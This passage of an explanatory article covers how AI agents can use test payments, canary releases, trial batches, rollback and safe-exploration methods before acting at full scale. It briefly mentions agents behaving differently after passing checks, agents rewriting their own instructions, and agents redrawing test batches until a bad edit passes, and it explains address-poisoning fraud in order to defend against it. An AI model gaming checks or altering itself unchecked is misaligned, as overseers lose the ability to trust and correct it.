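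The proposal has three stated limits. It fails if the software wrongly labels an irreversible payment as reversible. It also needs a test that predicts how the full payment will go, and somebody has to design one for each type of action and keep it up to date. Finally, fintechpov says the thresholds are business decisions that mathematics can't settle. This is only partly right, because the break-even rule gives a threshold once the company has estimated its error rates and losses, although those estimates require judgement.

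fintechpov also calls a misleading pass worse than no test. That depends on what the agent does next. A useless test wastes only its own cost if the agent would have paid anyway, but it does real harm if the agent would otherwise have phoned the supplier.

### A correct test followed by a wrong payment

On 19 December 2025, someone lost almost $50 million in USDT, another dollar stablecoin, minutes after making a successful test payment. ForkLog's *Investor Loses Nearly $50 Million in Address Poisoning Attack* (2025) reports that the victim first sent 50 USDT to the correct address. A transfer of 0.005 USDT then put a different address with the same first three and last four characters in the victim's transaction history. The victim copied that address from the history and sent it 49,999,950 USDT, the rest of 50 million.

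BeInCrypto's *Crypto Trader Suffers $50 million Loss Following Address Poisoning Attack* (2025) also reports the $50 test, and CyLab (2026), Carnegie Mellon University's security institute, says its monitoring system detected the loss. CoinGape's *Nearly $50M in USDT Stolen After Address Poisoning Scam* reports that the thief soon swapped the USDT for other currencies and sent money to Tornado Cash, a service that hides where funds came from. Tether, which issues USDT, can freeze its own tokens but not ether.

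The technique, address poisoning, exploits the way wallets shorten a 40-character address to its first and last few characters. *There Will Be Spam* (2026) explains that attackers generate large numbers of addresses in advance and watch the blockchain for transfers involving similar ones. When they find a match, they send a tiny or zero-value payment, or a worthless imitation token, so that their address appears in the victim's history.

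A test payment can give the attacker this opportunity, because payments on a public blockchain are visible to everyone. *The Anatomy of Address Poisoning on Ethereum* (Dau, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from May 2024 in which a victim sent 0.05 ether to the right address, possibly as a test. A few minutes later, the victim received the same amount of a fake token from a lookalike address. About an hour after that, the victim sent roughly $70 million in tokens to the lookalike address.

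Such mistakes are rare, but attackers make a great many attempts. Dau and colleagues counted about 56 million poisoning transfers on Ethereum between November 2022 and May 2025, and 4,209 mistaken payments worth $166 million. That is about one success in 13,000, close to CyLab's estimate of one in 10,000 for an earlier period on two blockchains. A payer can also be misled by the poisoned history of another address. In one case, the attacker had targeted a different address that paid the same recipient, but the victim still sent about 29 ether to the lookalike address.

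Software can easily compare two complete addresses, so an agent should be able to avoid this trap. But the agent may still fall for it if its wallet tool returns shortened addresses, or if it searches the history for "the address I just tested". A language model can also make a mistake when copying a long string of characters.

### Paying the destination that passed the test

The defence is to lock the full payment to the exact destination used in the test. Before the test, the payment software saves a record of the complete address, the network and the token. It uses that record to send the test and marks it as confirmed once the supplier replies. To make the full payment, the agent gives the software the record's name and an amount, and the software fills in the destination. The agent never copies an address, so nothing in the transaction history can change where the money goes.

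The same method works for bank payments, where the record would hold the bank's routing number, the account number and the name on the account. Any change to these details should cancel the confirmation and require a new test. Confirmations should also expire, because suppliers close accounts and move to new wallets.

CyLab similarly advises people to keep a list of trusted addresses. A list alone would have stopped the December payment but not the payment on the wrong network. In the draft technical standard *A Signed Instruction Is Not Settlement*, Das (2026) argues that a valid signature shows that a message came through an approved channel, but not that anyone authorized the specific amount, recipient and payment rail. The draft is one person's proposal, not an adopted standard.

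Binding can't help if the tested destination belongs to a fraudster. It also can't show how an honest-looking supplier will behave when more money is involved. A seller who plans to disappear with the payment for a $40,000 order has a reason to deliver a $200 trial order on time. Lionel Grosclaude, who runs the payments-testing company Fime, gives a similar warning about AI agents, quoted in Fintech News Singapore, that an agent may pass the checks when it joins a payment system and behave differently later.

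For this risk, the company should limit what the seller could gain by cheating. It could split the $40,000 order into four deliveries and pay for each after inspecting it, or put the money in escrow, where a third party holds it until the goods arrive. Neither method requires the agent to predict whether the seller is honest.

### What agent payment protocols check

Several companies have designed ways for agents to pay without a person completing the checkout. x402, which began at the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, uses the web status code 402, which means "payment required". An agent requests some data, and the server replies with a price. The agent then signs a payment, usually in USDC, and resends the request with the payment attached. Forrester's *Why Stripe’s Machine Payments Protocol Signals A Turning Point For Micropayments* reports that payments settle in under two seconds with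 no protocol fee.

Blockchain payments by agents are still small in total. OpenZeppelin (2026), a blockchain security company, cites an estimate by the research firm Keyrock that agents made 176 million such payments worth $73 million between May 2025 and April 2026, or about 41 cents each. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) reported in July that x402 volumes had fallen substantially, raising the question of whether incentives had inflated the early figures.

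Other designs focus on proving what the user allowed. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), the user signs a mandate. Future Nexus describes it as a permission slip that specifies the agent, payment method, products, merchants and spending limits. The payment company Stripe has a token with similar limits. In a demonstration described by AI Engineer (2026), a seller tried to charge $50 to a token with a $25 limit, and Stripe rejected the charge.

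A mandate limits how much an agent can lose, but it isn't a probe because it produces no new evidence about the recipient. If a user authorizes up to $500 at a shop that never delivers, every signature will still be valid. x402 also has an "upto" option, where the buyer signs a maximum and the seller collects the actual price afterwards. This resembles a card hold, but the seller decides when to collect, so the buyer can't inspect the result and then refuse to pay.

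An agent can make a small test payment before a large one on any of these systems. But these accounts of x402, AP2 and Stripe's token don't describe a built-in rule that blocks the large payment until the recipient has confirmed the small one. A company that wants such a rule should plan to build it into its own payment software.

### When small payments add up

An agent that makes only tiny payments can still commit a lot of money without checking anything. At 41 cents every ten seconds, it would spend about $3,500 a day. In an example from fintechpov, an agent buys prices from a data service and keeps paying when they are out of date, because they look just like current ones. Each payment succeeds and is below the single-transaction limit.

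Checking every purchase would be wasteful. Suppose the service's data has a 5% chance of being out of date, and comparing a few results with an independent source costs $2 and catches the problem 80% of the time. On a single 41-cent purchase, the check would save less than two cents on average. But if the agent plans to buy 10,000 prices from the same service, one check at the start would save $164 on average, before counting any damage from acting on bad data.

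The first few purchases from a new seller can serve as test payments if the agent examines what it bought, since a receipt shows only that the seller got the money. fintechpov recommends basing limits on the total spent and the quality of what arrives. The software could allow $5 of purchases, then require a comparison with another source before raising the limit to $50. It should repeat the comparison at random times, because a seller who knows when the checks happen can provide good data only then.

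The software also has to add up payments across sellers and agents. One operator can run a hundred services under different names, and ten agents that each stay below a $50 limit can spend nearly $500 with the same seller. A daily limit for the whole company would cap the loss even if the agents don't detect that the services are connected.

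## Canary releases and trial batches

When previews and checks leave an important effect unknown, an agent can first carry out a small part of the real action, called a canary. Software companies release new versions this way. The name comes from the canaries that miners took underground because gas affected the birds sooner than it affected people.

A canary release can harm the users who get a faulty version, but it shows how actual users, data and connected systems respond, which a dry run can't.

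### The canary procedure

Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's *Site Reliability Workbook*, describes a procedure with four steps:

1. Choose a small share of the machines or users as the canary, and keep others as a control group.
2. Apply the change only to the canary.
3. Compare a few chosen measures between the two groups for a set time.
4. Extend the change if the canary does no worse than the control group. Otherwise, restore the old version and investigate.

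In Google's example, a new version of a web service fails 20% of requests. If the company releases it to everyone, one request in five fails until engineers fix the problem. If a canary release sends only 5% of the traffic to the new version, 1% of all requests fail. That can be hard to notice in the overall figures, so the engineers need to count errors separately for each version. They then see a 20% error rate in the canary and almost no errors in the control group.

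Comparing the service before and after the change is less reliable because traffic varies over time. After a Monday release, for example, engineers might compare a working day with a weekend. A control group receives traffic over the same period as the canary. But the two groups often share a database, and a faulty canary that overloads it will slow both down. Google therefore recommends also setting absolute limits, such as a maximum error rate.

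Google suggests using at most about a dozen measures and choosing those that best reflect problems users would notice. Failed requests and slow responses are better choices than processor use, which can rise without harming anybody. Setting the limits too strictly raises the false-alarm rate f, while setting them too loosely raises the false-pass rate m. The measures also have to cover the right period. A 30-minute canary judged on errors in the past hour can fail because of errors from before it started.

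The canary should run long enough, and at the right time, to meet normal conditions. Many performance faults appear only under heavy load, so a release that passes at three in the morning may still fail at noon. If the service processes long jobs, the canary has to last at least as long as one job. Google suggests starting with a very small group to catch obvious problems such as crashes, then using a larger group to look for subtler ones.

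Engineers can also test a new version with artificial requests, but these often differ from real users' requests. They aren't always safe either. Google gives the example of a billing system that might respond to them by charging real customers.

There is some evidence that canary releases prevent many incidents. In *Canary analysis*, Davidovich and Chamley report that the navigation company Waze, where Davidovich works, estimates that canaries can prevent a quarter of all its incidents.

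### How many cases to try

Suppose a fault affects a share q of cases, and an agent tries n cases chosen at random. Each case avoids the fault with probability 1 − q, so all n avoid it with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance that the fault appears at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^n

| Share of cases affected, q | n = 20 | n = 50 | n = 300 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
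| 1% | 18% | 39% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 5% | 26% | 63% |

A trial of 50 cases will almost certainly reveal a fault that affects one case in ten, but will probably miss one that affects one in a hundred. For a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects a fraction q of cases, the agent needs to try about 3/q cases.

The same arithmetic shows how much a clean trial proves. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) is written for surgeons who report no complications from an operation. After n operations without a complication, the upper 95% limit on the complication rate is about 3/n, for n above 30. If the true rate were 3/n, n clean cases in a row would happen only about 5% of the time.

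If an agent edits 300 of 5,000 records without a mistake, up to about 1% of the remaining 4,700, or 47 records, could still go wrong. After only 50 clean edits, the limit is 6%, or nearly 300 records. A small trial can't show that every record will be right, so if every record must be, the agent has to check all of them after the edit.

The formula holds only if the agent recognizes every fault it encounters. If its check catches only half of them, a trial of 300 has a 78% chance, rather than 95%, of revealing a 1% fault.

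It also assumes that a single bad case is enough to reveal the fault. In a web service, some requests fail even when the software is healthy. Suppose 1% normally fail and a new version raises that to 2%. In 300 requests, engineers would expect six failures instead of three, but a healthy version would produce six or more about 8% of the time. In 3,000 requests, they would expect 60 instead of 30, a difference much less likely to happen by chance.

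### Stopping early without fooling yourself

An agent shouldn't have to finish a trial of 300 records if the first five are all wrong. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test that lets people stop sampling as soon as they have enough evidence.

Suppose a company will accept an edit that gets 1% of records wrong but not one that gets 5% wrong. It allows a 5% false-alarm rate and a 5% false-pass rate. The agent starts with a score of 1 and updates it after each record. A wrong record is five times as likely if the edit is bad, so the agent multiplies the score by 5. A right record is slightly less likely if the edit is bad, so the agent multiplies by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96.

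The agent stops and undoes the edit if the score reaches (1 − m)/f, which is 19 here. It accepts the edit if the score falls to m/(1 − f), or 1/19. The agent therefore stops the trial if two of the first eight records are wrong, and accepts the edit after 72 right records in a row. If it finds one wrong record, it needs 111 right ones to accept the edit.

A test of fixed size with the same error rates needs 181 records. By Wald's approximate formula, the sequential test needs about 107 records on average if the edit gets 1% of records wrong and about 64 if it gets 5% wrong. It can need more when the true rate is between the two, so the company should also set a maximum number of records.

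People often try to save time by running an ordinary test repeatedly and stopping when the result looks clear. This causes more false alarms, because each check is another chance to see an extreme result at random. If engineers check at five evenly spaced points and stop at the first alarm, a test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate has an actual rate of about 14%. With ten checks, the rate is about 19%. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022), which describes canary testing at Netflix, explains this problem and solves it with sequential tests that remain valid however often engineers check.

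The opposite mistake, dismissing a real error as a one-off and trying another batch, is more dangerous for an agent. Suppose an edit gets 5% of records wrong and the agent tests it on batches of 20. Each batch has a 36% chance of being clean, so an agent that keeps drawing batches until one is clean has an 89% chance of approving the bad edit within five attempts. The software around the agent should therefore keep the results of every batch, including those the agent dismissed.

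### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows devices, according to The Hacker News (2024). CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the fault got through several rounds of testing.

CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs in the core of Windows and looks for signs of an attack. The company updates it with new versions of the program and with files of detection rules, which it can send out quickly when a new threat appears. In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a type of rule that could check 21 pieces of information about an event, but the program supplied only 20.

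At first this did no harm, because every rule of this type accepted any value for the 21st item, so the program never had to read it. One of the two rules that CrowdStrike released on 19 July required a particular value. A validation tool checked the rule as if the program would supply all 21 items, so the rule passed. When Windows next reported an event of the relevant kind, Falcon tried to read a value that didn't exist, and the computer crashed.

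CrowdStrike had not released these rules in stages. A canary would almost certainly have caught the fault, because the fault affected a large share of the machines that received the file. Even a few dozen ordinary Windows computers would probably have been enough. Many of the affected machines crashed again whenever they restarted, so staff had to repair them by hand, which is much easier with a few dozen computers than with millions. The number of Windows sensors online did not return to about 99% of its usual level until 29 July.

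None of CrowdStrike's earlier releases or tests could have revealed the fault, because none of them made the program read the 21st item. This was true of the stress test, all 12 automated test cases, and four releases of the same type of rule between March and April. According to the company's preliminary review, those four releases worked as expected, which gave it reason to trust the update. In the formula, n should count only trials that could have gone wrong in the way the agent is worried about, so for this fault n was zero.

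By August, CrowdStrike had added a check that the number of items matched and tests that required a particular value for each item. It also began testing every new rule individually. New rules now go to a canary group and then to successively larger groups, and the company waits after each step to collect data. It can withdraw a rule if a problem appears. Customers can also choose when and where to install these updates.

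Staged release delays new detection rules, and an attack may succeed during the delay. But a fault that crashes most machines would appear quickly, so the first stage could be short.

### Trial batches for an agent's edits

An agent with thousands of similar actions to take can use the same method. Suppose a company asks an agent to convert 5,000 customers' phone numbers to international format. The agent writes a script that removes everything except the digits and adds +1, the code for the United States and Canada.

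The list is in order of customer number. The first 4,400 customers have ordinary American numbers. The next 500 are British customers from a company the business bought, and the last 100 have American numbers with an office extension. The script gives every British number the wrong country code and runs each extension into the main number, so 12% of its results are wrong.

If the agent tests the first ten records, it will find no errors. It would find none in the first 300 either, and if it then used the 3/n rule, it would wrongly conclude that the fault rate was probably below 1%. The first records in a list are often the oldest and tend to share a source and format, so testing more of them adds little information.

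Ten records drawn at random would have a 72% chance of including at least one error, but only an 18% chance of including a number with an extension. If the agent instead took ten from each group, it would find both faults with only 30 records.

The agent can form the groups using facts such as the customer's country, the record's source and the number's length. It should also include unusual records, such as those with empty fields or the longest entries. It won't think of every relevant difference, so it also needs a random sample from the whole list. Ordinary software should draw this sample, because language models tend to favour some choices when asked to pick at random.

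The agent can then proceed as follows:

1. Save the old values and write down the condition for stopping, such as "any wrong number".
2. Edit the 30 records from the different groups.
3. Read the records back from the database and check them independently of the script.
4. If they are all right, edit 300 records chosen at random and check those.
5. Edit the rest in batches of about 1,000, checking each batch before starting the next.

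The script's message that it updated 30 records shows only that it wrote something. A useful check would run the new numbers through a standard phone-number validator and compare each country code with the customer's billing address. If the agent writes its own checker, it may build in the assumption that all the customers are American, and the checker will approve the British numbers too.

When a batch fails, the agent should restore the old values, fix the script and start again with a small batch. The new batch should contain the records that failed and some that the agent hasn't seen. Otherwise the agent might write a fix that works only for the records it has examined.

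Some effects take time to appear. If a nightly job sends text messages to the edited numbers, the agent should wait until the job has run before enlarging the batch. It can then compare the rate of failed deliveries among customers whose numbers it edited with the rate among the rest, who serve as the control group.

Batches aren't necessary if the agent can check all 5,000 numbers automatically, because it can make the whole edit in one database transaction and commit only if every number passes. Batches are more useful when the agent can't observe an effect until the change is live, or when checking takes a person's time. If nobody can undo the action, as with sending emails, any mistake in the trial permanently affects the people in it. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on the break-even rule and on whether the agent has permission to expose them to it.

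### Undoing repairs that make a system worse

An agent repairing a broken cloud service may not be able to test a repair on a small sample first, because the fault is in one particular place, but it can still treat each repair as a trial. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that applies a repair, measures the result and undoes the repair if it made things worse.

STRATUS uses separate agents to detect a failure, diagnose it, repair it and undo failed repairs. The first two can only read. Before a repair, STRATUS records the state of the service. The repair agent then runs up to 20 commands, and STRATUS calculates a severity score:

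severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive, and severity is infinite if the whole system is down. STRATUS keeps the repair if severity is no higher than before and undoes it otherwise. In one of the paper's examples, severity rises from 15 to 22 during an upgrade and then falls to 11, so STRATUS keeps the upgrade. In another, a faulty program image raises severity from 15 to 30, so STRATUS restores the earlier state.

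Severity is therefore never above its starting level once a repair has finished. This guarantee requires that only one agent can make changes at a time, that each repair has a limited number of commands, and that the undo restores the earlier state exactly. To meet the last condition, STRATUS saves each object before changing it and restores the objects in reverse order. It rejects actions it can't undo or replaces them with ones it can, for example by moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it. It also uses Kubernetes' dry-run mode where possible. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult in practice, especially when a change affects data inside an application or an outside system.

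STRATUS was tested with OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o on simulated failures from two benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench. The table shows the share of problems that each version solved.

| Version | AIOpsLab (13 problems) | ITBench (18 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS with retries and undo | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| Retries without undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| One attempt only | 15.4% | 11.1% |
| Best other agent using GPT-4o | 46.2% | 9.2% |

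On AIOpsLab, STRATUS solved nine problems with undo and three without it, apparently because failed repairs that weren't undone left the service in a worse state for the next attempt. STRATUS averaged 13.5 minutes and 88 cents per problem, compared with 3.7 minutes and 21 cents for the best other agent.

On ITBench, undo did not change the success rate. In eight of the problems, the simulated fault disappeared when the agent restarted the affected program, so the agent rarely needed a more dangerous repair. Chen and colleagues point out that restarting might not work for real faults that persist, such as a wrong setting. The ITBench result is therefore weak evidence of how well STRATUS would repair a real service.

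The value of undo also depends on how often the first repair fails. GPT-4o solved only two of the 13 AIOpsLab problems on its first attempt. A stronger model would probably need to undo fewer repairs, although each failure could still do as much damage.

The severity score is an imperfect test of a repair. It compares the service before and after the change without a control group, so STRATUS may keep a useless repair because traffic happened to fall. It may also keep a repair with a harmful side effect that doesn't trigger an alert. Operators could reduce these risks by watching the service for longer before making a repair permanent. According to *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), evidence for practices like this still comes mainly from code repositories and test systems rather than live services.

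### Canaries for an agent's own updates

Some agents rewrite their own instructions, memory or tools after finding what seems to be a better way to work, and such a change can affect every later task. In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, Lonkar (2026) proposes that each update pass an offline test and then a canary before it becomes permanent.

The agent first freezes the update so that it can't change during testing. A separate process then tests it on new tasks. The update must improve at least one chosen measure by a minimum amount and comply with fixed rules, such as limits on which tools the agent can use. It also must not reduce any protected ability by more than a set margin, compared with a fixed earlier version of the agent. If the comparison were always with the latest version, ten updates that each lowered accuracy by one percentage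 point could all pass, and accuracy would fall by ten points.

An update that passes testing goes into limited use as a canary. The company can restrict which users it serves, which tools and data it can access, how many tool calls it makes and how much it spends. Someone must have the authority to stop the canary, under conditions set beforehand. Lonkar also rules out repeatedly checking the results of an ordinary statistical test before it ends. The agent can't modify the update during the canary, because the company would then be monitoring an untested version.

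Lonkar tested the offline statistics only in a simulation, which did not include the canary. The simulation modelled an automatic grader that scored updates too generously. With the most generous grader, a rule that did not correct for this error accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 series of ten updates. Lonkar's method, which estimates the grader's error from a separate sample, accepted no harmful updates. But when that sample misrepresented the grader's error, the method accepted harmful updates in all 3,000 series.

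The method also needs a lot of data. In one of Lonkar's planning examples, testing the first update takes about 85,000 observations for each measure, and later updates need more. Few companies could collect that much data for every change to an agent's instructions. The rest would have to use a less demanding test and rely more on the canary, which has no statistical guarantee under Lonkar's proof.

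If the canary fails, the company restores the previous version of the agent. Lonkar warns that this doesn't reverse what the update has already done outside the system. Suppose a customer-service agent rewrites its refund instructions, and the new version sends 40 refunds to people who weren't entitled to them. Restoring the old instructions stops further improper refunds but doesn't recover the money. If the agent also saved wrong conclusions in its memory, the company has to restore the memory separately.

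For an agent that can change records or trigger outside actions, Lonkar suggests requiring approval or using shadow mode, in which the new version handles copies of real requests without acting on them. A company whose agent sends refunds could compare the refunds the new version would have sent with those the old version sent, and have someone examine the differences. It could then let the new version send a few small refunds, capping the total at an amount the company can afford to lose.

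## What a small trial shows about the full action

Every probe relies on the assumption that the small action resembles the full one in the respects that determine whether the full one will go well. Capping an agent's first refunds limits what the company can lose, but it doesn't make those refunds good evidence about later ones. If refunds above $500 go through a different approval system, a thousand successful $5 refunds provide no evidence about that system. This problem is separate from sampling error, because issuing more $5 refunds wouldn't reduce it.

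Researchers in safe exploration have made the assumption precise. They study how a learner can try unfamiliar actions without entering states it can't leave. Most of their learners are robots or simulated characters trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards.

### How far one result reaches

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) presents SafeOpt, an algorithm for finding a good option when even trying a bad one is unacceptable. One application is electrical stimulation of an injured spinal cord, where a therapist wants the most helpful setting but some settings are painful. Sui and colleagues call the task hopeless without any assumptions, so SafeOpt starts from at least one option already known to be safe and assumes a limit on how much outcomes can differ between similar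 options.

Let h be the lowest acceptable outcome and L the most that the outcome can change per unit of distance between options. Let ℓ(x) be a lower bound on the outcome of an option x that the learner has tried, allowing for measurement error. An untried option x′ counts as safe if

ℓ(x) − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ h

Suppose an agent moves customer records to a new database in batches, and the server cancels any batch that takes more than ten seconds. The outcome is the number of seconds left before the limit, so the threshold h is 0. A trial batch of 10 records finishes with at least 6 seconds to spare. If each extra record adds at most 0.2 seconds, 30 more records add at most 6 seconds, so the agent can safely move up to 40 records at once.

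The agent can then use a larger batch to extend the guarantee. If each record actually adds only 0.05 seconds, a batch of 40 leaves 4.5 seconds, so batches of up to 62 are guaranteed to be safe. A batch of 62 leaves 3.4 seconds and extends the limit to 79. The guaranteed limit keeps rising in smaller and smaller steps towards the true limit of 130, and the agent never has to try a batch that fails.

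SafeOpt chooses its trials in a similar way. It narrows the options it classifies as safe to those that might be the best or might enlarge the safe region, then tries the one with the most uncertain outcome. It may never find the best option overall, because a band of dangerous options can separate that option from the starting point.

Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on old film ratings, treating any film rated below average as unsafe. For a user who had given *Return of the Jedi* five out of five, SafeOpt's first four recommendations were all safe. An ordinary algorithm's fourth recommendation was *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, which the user had rated below average. On data from rats with spinal injuries, the ordinary algorithm soon chose an unsafe setting, while SafeOpt safely explored a large share of the settings it could reach.

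### When the limit is wrong

The guarantee depends on an accurate L. If L is too high, the agent is slower than it needs to be. At 0.4 seconds per record, for example, the first result would justify batches of only 25. If L is too low, the agent can cause the failure it was trying to avoid. If a record can add 0.3 seconds, batches may fail above 30 records even though the formula gives a limit of 40. The agent can't learn L from its first trial, because one measurement doesn't show how fast the outcome changes.

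A sudden threshold is worse. Some databases lock individual records during a small change but the whole table during a large one. Suppose this happens at 35 records, and the batch then has to wait 20 seconds for other users to finish. A batch of 35 fails, although a batch of 34 has at least 1.2 seconds to spare, because the 35th record adds a hundred times the assumed maximum. If the agent set L high enough to allow for such a jump, the trial with 10 records wouldn't justify adding even one more.

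Payments have similar thresholds. Suppose a bank automatically releases payments below $10,000 and holds larger ones for a fraud review. An agent could make successful payments of $1, $100 and $9,000 and still have a $12,000 payment held for a week. The agent is more likely to discover such a limit by reading the bank's terms or asking the bank than by sending more small payments.

Even in engineering, where outcomes often change smoothly, SafeOpt's guarantee can be hard to obtain. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, report that all the earlier implementations they know of replace the proven error margins with a convenient constant, usually 2, which invalidates the guarantee. Their simulations show that this can lead to unsafe choices. To calculate the proven margins, engineers need an upper limit on a mathematical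 measure of the unknown function's complexity, which they currently cannot derive from what they know about a machine.

Fiedler and colleagues propose a version whose safety depends only on a known L and a limit on measurement error. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) extends it to several safety requirements at once. An engineer can sometimes get L from physics or a detailed simulation. An agent working with another company's software usually has neither, so it should treat any extrapolation from small sizes to large ones as a guess unless the documentation supports it.

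### Keeping a way back

A learner can also limit itself to places from which it can probably return. For example, a beginner flying a model helicopter stays low enough to land safely just by cutting the power. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines a plan as safe at level δ if, whenever somebody stops it, the learner can get back to its starting point with probability at least δ. Finding all such plans is computationally intractable in general, so the paper's algorithm uses a stricter condition that it can check efficiently.

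The method was tested on a simulated rover exploring two square kilometres of Mars. The rover could drive down steep slopes but climb only gentle ones, so it could get stuck in a crater. The table shows how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain in 15,000 steps, measured as a fall in entropy.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
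| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

In Moldovan and Abbeel's experiments, the unrestricted rover soon got stuck in a crater and learned the least of those that could explore. Requiring a 98% chance of return more than doubled what the rover learned, and lowering the requirement to 70% let it learn far more than that. When they required certainty of return, the rover couldn't explore at all.

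The rover also did badly when it checked for a way back only on a single averaged map. With a 98% requirement, this version did as poorly as the unrestricted one. A route can look passable on an average of several possible maps even if the rover would get stuck on some of them. An agent that plans around its single best guess, as the PocketOS agent may have done, makes the same mistake.

Moldovan and Abbeel add that an agent must know which way back works, not just that one exists. If one of two backups is good and restoring the wrong one overwrites the other, an agent that doesn't know which is which has no safe way back. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) combines the return condition with SafeOpt's growing safe region, so a rover moves only to safe places that it can leave.

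POLAR searches a hand-written list of reversing steps for a way back. In *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017), a simulated robot instead learns a reset policy, which returns it to the start, alongside the forward policy that does the task. Before each forward action, the program estimates how well the reset policy would work afterwards. In the simplest case, this estimate is the probability that the reset will succeed. If the estimate is below a set minimum, the program cancels the action and the reset policy takes over.

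In a small grid world, raising the minimum from 0 to 0.4 meant that a person would have had to reset the environment 78% less often, and solving the task took no more steps. In a task where an arm pushes a puck, the method needed half as many manual resets as ordinary training and eventually earned the same reward. With a simulated cheetah running along a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many resets as ordinary training and ended with a higher reward.

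Eysenbach and colleagues concede that their program can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one and needed a manual reset. It also treats all manual resets as equally bad, whether a robot has pushed a block out of reach or broken a glass.

Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, estimate reversibility from the order in which events occur. A dropped glass is always whole before it is broken, while a bouncing ball can be high or low first. The researchers shuffle pairs of events from a record of past behaviour and train a neural network to put them back in order. If the network predicts with high confidence that one event comes first, the method treats the change as irreversible and can penalize or block actions that cause it.

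*Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021) reports results for both versions, the block and the penalty. In a game of balancing a pole on a cart, a program that chose moves at random but blocked those that looked irreversible lasted the maximum of 50,000 steps. Standard learning programs typically lasted fewer than 3,000. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, only about 1% of actions are irreversible, but roughly half the levels require at least one, so a strict block would make many levels impossible. A program that used the penalty instead solved virtually every level.

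The order of events is only indirect evidence about reversibility, and it depends on whose behaviour was recorded. An agent that learned in a test environment where a script restores every deleted table overnight would estimate that deletion is reversible. That estimate would be dangerously wrong in the live system, where nothing restores the tables.

These methods were developed on small simulated tasks, before language-model agents were common. A more recent paper, *Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025), criticizes the event-order method for depending on one learner's habits and for never undoing a bad step. Its program estimates how often it gets back to a state within a fixed number of steps, and returns to the previous state whenever an action is much worse than expected. In a simple game about walking beside a cliff, this reduced falls by more than 99.8%, and the researchers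 found that the rollback was mainly responsible. But the game lets the program return to the previous state without penalty, so the result shows how valuable a perfect undo would be without showing how an agent could get one.

Researchers have since given language-model agents similar abilities. *EvoUndo* (2026) finds that language models can reliably write programs to undo their own changes, provided the language used for those programs suits the structure of what they need to restore. Its experiments ran in isolated sandboxes. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) lets agents return to an earlier point and try again in four test environments, including Sokoban and ScienceWorld, but warns that going back doesn't reverse consequences in real-world systems.

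### What a learner can't find out alone

Suppose a learner faces two untried actions, one leading to permanent success and the other to permanent failure. If it knows nothing about either and has nobody to ask, it can't find out which is which without risking permanent failure. More careful exploration doesn't help, because there is no smaller step to take first. Each method described so far avoids this problem by assuming a safe starting point, a limit on how fast outcomes change, a belief about the terrain, or mistakes that somebody can repair.

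Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a learner that can also ask a mentor what to do in the current situation. They first prove that if the learner asks on a shrinking share of its steps, then in the worst case its chance of disaster approaches 100%, even if the mentor would never cause one.

Their proof divides the possible situations into many groups, each with its own correct action, so an answer about one group gives no information about the others. A learner that asks few questions has to guess in most groups. Each wrong guess may carry only a small risk, but the risks add up. If a learner guesses wrong 500 times with a 1% chance of disaster each time, it has less than a 1% chance of avoiding disaster.

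The learner can do better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn from examples. In an algorithm by Plaut and colleagues, the learner compares each new situation with those in which it has already asked for help. It takes an action on its own if the mentor chose that action in a similar enough situation, and otherwise asks. Over a long enough period, the learner becomes almost as good as the mentor at avoiding disaster, and the share of steps on which it asks approaches zero.

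This result needs a similarity assumption much like SafeOpt's. If the mentor chose an action in one situation, then taking that action in another situation can be less safe than the mentor's choice there by at most L times the distance between the two situations. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, use the same assumption to prove that a learner can also earn nearly as much reward as its mentor while asking for help less and less often. They believe this may be the first such proof for an unknown, unbounded environment where some mistakes are permanent and nobody resets the learner.

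Plaut and colleagues consider what happens if the risk of cancer jumps once a spot on an X-ray exceeds 3 mm. If the learner compares spots only by size, it will treat 3 mm and 3.1 mm as similar even though their risks differ, and the assumption fails. They reply that a better description would treat the two spots as dissimilar. This is right, but it helps only if whoever builds the comparison already knows that the risk changes at 3 mm. In the bank example, they would likewise need to know about the $10,000 limit.

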